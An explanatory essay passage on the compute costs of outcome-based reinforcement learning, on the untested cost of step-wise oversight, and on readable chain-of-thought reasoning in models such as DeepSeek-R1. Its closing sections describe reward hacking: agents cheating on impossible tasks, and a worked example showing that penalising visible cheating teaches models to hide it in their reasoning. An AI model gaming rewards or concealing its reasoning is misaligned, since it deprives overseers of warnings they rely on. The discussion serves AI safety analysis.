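### What outcome training costs

RL takes a lot of compute to teach a model. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much, using charts OpenAI had published for o1 and its successor o3. He compared two ways to raise a reasoning model's score: giving it more RL in training and letting it think for longer when it answers.

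On problems from the AIME, letting a model think 100 times as long typically raised its score from about 20 to about 80 percent. The same gain took about 10,000 times as much RL, so ten times as much RL helped about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Ord thought this was because RL extracts so little information from its computation. A model trained to predict text learns something from every word, while a model trained with RL may work through a long problem and learn only whether its answer was right.

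The early gains were still a bargain, because companies had started with so little RL. They became dearer as its share grew:

| RL computation compared with pretraining | Total training cost (pretraining = 1) | Effect of ten times as much RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.01 | 1.1 times as high |
| 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.8 times as high |
| Equal | 2 | 5.5 times as high |
| 10 times as much | 11 | 9.2 times as high |

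A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought other leading companies were not far behind. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL, which no company could afford. He concluded that cheap progress from RL was nearly over.

Ord's estimates are rough because he read slopes from charts with missing numbers, mostly for a single maths competition. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computation needed to run a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a model that thinks 30 times as long as its predecessor costs no more to run after about two and a half years. They also think companies have a reason to keep paying for RL, because agents that learn from their own experience can produce new training data when good human text runs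 out. Lambert leaves open how the balance between pretraining and RL will change, and whether RL teaches a model anything new or only draws out what it learned in pretraining.

If Ord is right, though, most of the gain from reasoning models comes from thinking for longer, and RL matters mainly because it teaches models to use the extra time well. Thinking for longer doesn't make a system a goal-seeker. A predictor that could use long chains of thought well without outcome rewards would get much of the same gain. Scientist AI's Explainer, which proposes hidden facts that bear on a question, attempts something like this, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

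### The missing measurement

The experiments on word problems and Go each compared two ways of training, but neither measured what a company would lose today by preventing goal-seeking in one of the strongest models. No developer appears to have published such a measurement. Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to reduce performance but did not estimate by how much for a leading model.

A fair test would train two copies of the same large base model on the same long tasks with the same amount of computation, one on final results and the other on an overseer's approval of each step. Researchers would then grade both on tasks that neither had seen, using checks that neither could fool. The checks matter because in the MONA test-writing experiment, ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward but wrote worse programs. A benchmark that an agent can cheat on will overstate how much performance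 is lost without outcome rewards.

Only a company with a very large budget could run this test at full scale, and it would cost about twice as much as an ordinary training run. Until one does, it is reasonable to think that prevention reduces a model's ability on long tasks, since every major developer has chosen outcome rewards. But nobody knows whether the loss is a few percent or most of that ability.

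### Reasoning that people can read

Like the older designs, reasoning models think in more or less ordinary language, so an overseer can read how they reached an answer. Uesato and colleagues had hoped that readable steps would help people notice when a system was getting good results through deception. Christiano had wanted the overseer to approve an agent's internal decisions. A chain of thought is the closest thing developers have to this, though it omits much of the network's calculation.

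Outcome rewards do nothing to keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero's was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, *DeepSeek-R1* describes starting the final model on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning, and adding a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. The effect of the whole programme was mixed:

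| Test | R1-Zero | Early version after the examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 percent | 59.0 percent | 79.8 percent |
| Chinese maths olympiad (2024) | 88.1 percent | 58.0 percent | 78.8 percent |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 percent | 66.1 percent | 71.5 percent |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6 percent | 71.7 percent | 83.3 percent |

DeepSeek blamed the early drop in reasoning on the small number of examples, and more RL reversed most of it. The final model also had other training, so the remaining losses can't be attributed to readability alone.

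A model's reasoning can contain unsafe material that its answer leaves out, so an overseer who reads only the answers can miss it. DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench, which measures how models handle harmful requests, with the separate filter that protects its public service turned off. R1 was safe 58.0 percent of the time when only its answers were judged, and 35.0 percent when its reasoning was included. DeepSeek traced much of R1's poor result to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so the result is not evidence of a hidden plan.

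This makes it tempting to reward reasoning that looks good, and doing so can destroy its value as a warning. Suppose an agent receives an impossible task, as many of the Hugging Face agents did. In 1,000 attempts by the original model, 890 are honest and fail, 100 cheat and say so in the reasoning, and 10 cheat without mentioning it. Cheating passes the test and earns a reward of 1. Training with β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of each cheating attempt by 148. The developers could then add a penalty that cancels the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating:

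| | Before training | Reward for the result only | Result, minus a penalty for visible cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 89 percent | 5 percent | 36 percent |
| Cheating that the reasoning reveals | 10 percent | 86 percent | 4 percent |
| Cheating that the reasoning hides | 1 percent | 9 percent | 60 percent |

The penalty reduces cheating from 95 percent to 64 percent, but an overseer who reads the reasoning would now find cheating in only 4 percent of attempts, down from 86 percent. Without the penalty, the developers would have seen at once that something was wrong with the task and could have withdrawn it.

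Developers who want to keep the warning therefore use the reasoning to find problems but don't train on how it looks. DeepSeek partly followed this practice. Its helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but its safety reward also covered the reasoning, which puts some pressure on the model to hide harmful thoughts. Lambert lists rewards for sticking to one language among the common methods of later projects. These rewards are milder because they affect how a model words its thoughts, not which thoughts it reveals.

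Reasoning can become hard to read even when developers don't train on it directly. A reward for correct answers favours whatever reasoning produces them, and R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning without any pressure to hide it. Developers can add rewards for clear text, but then they are again training on how the reasoning looks, and they may need to do so more as they use more RL.
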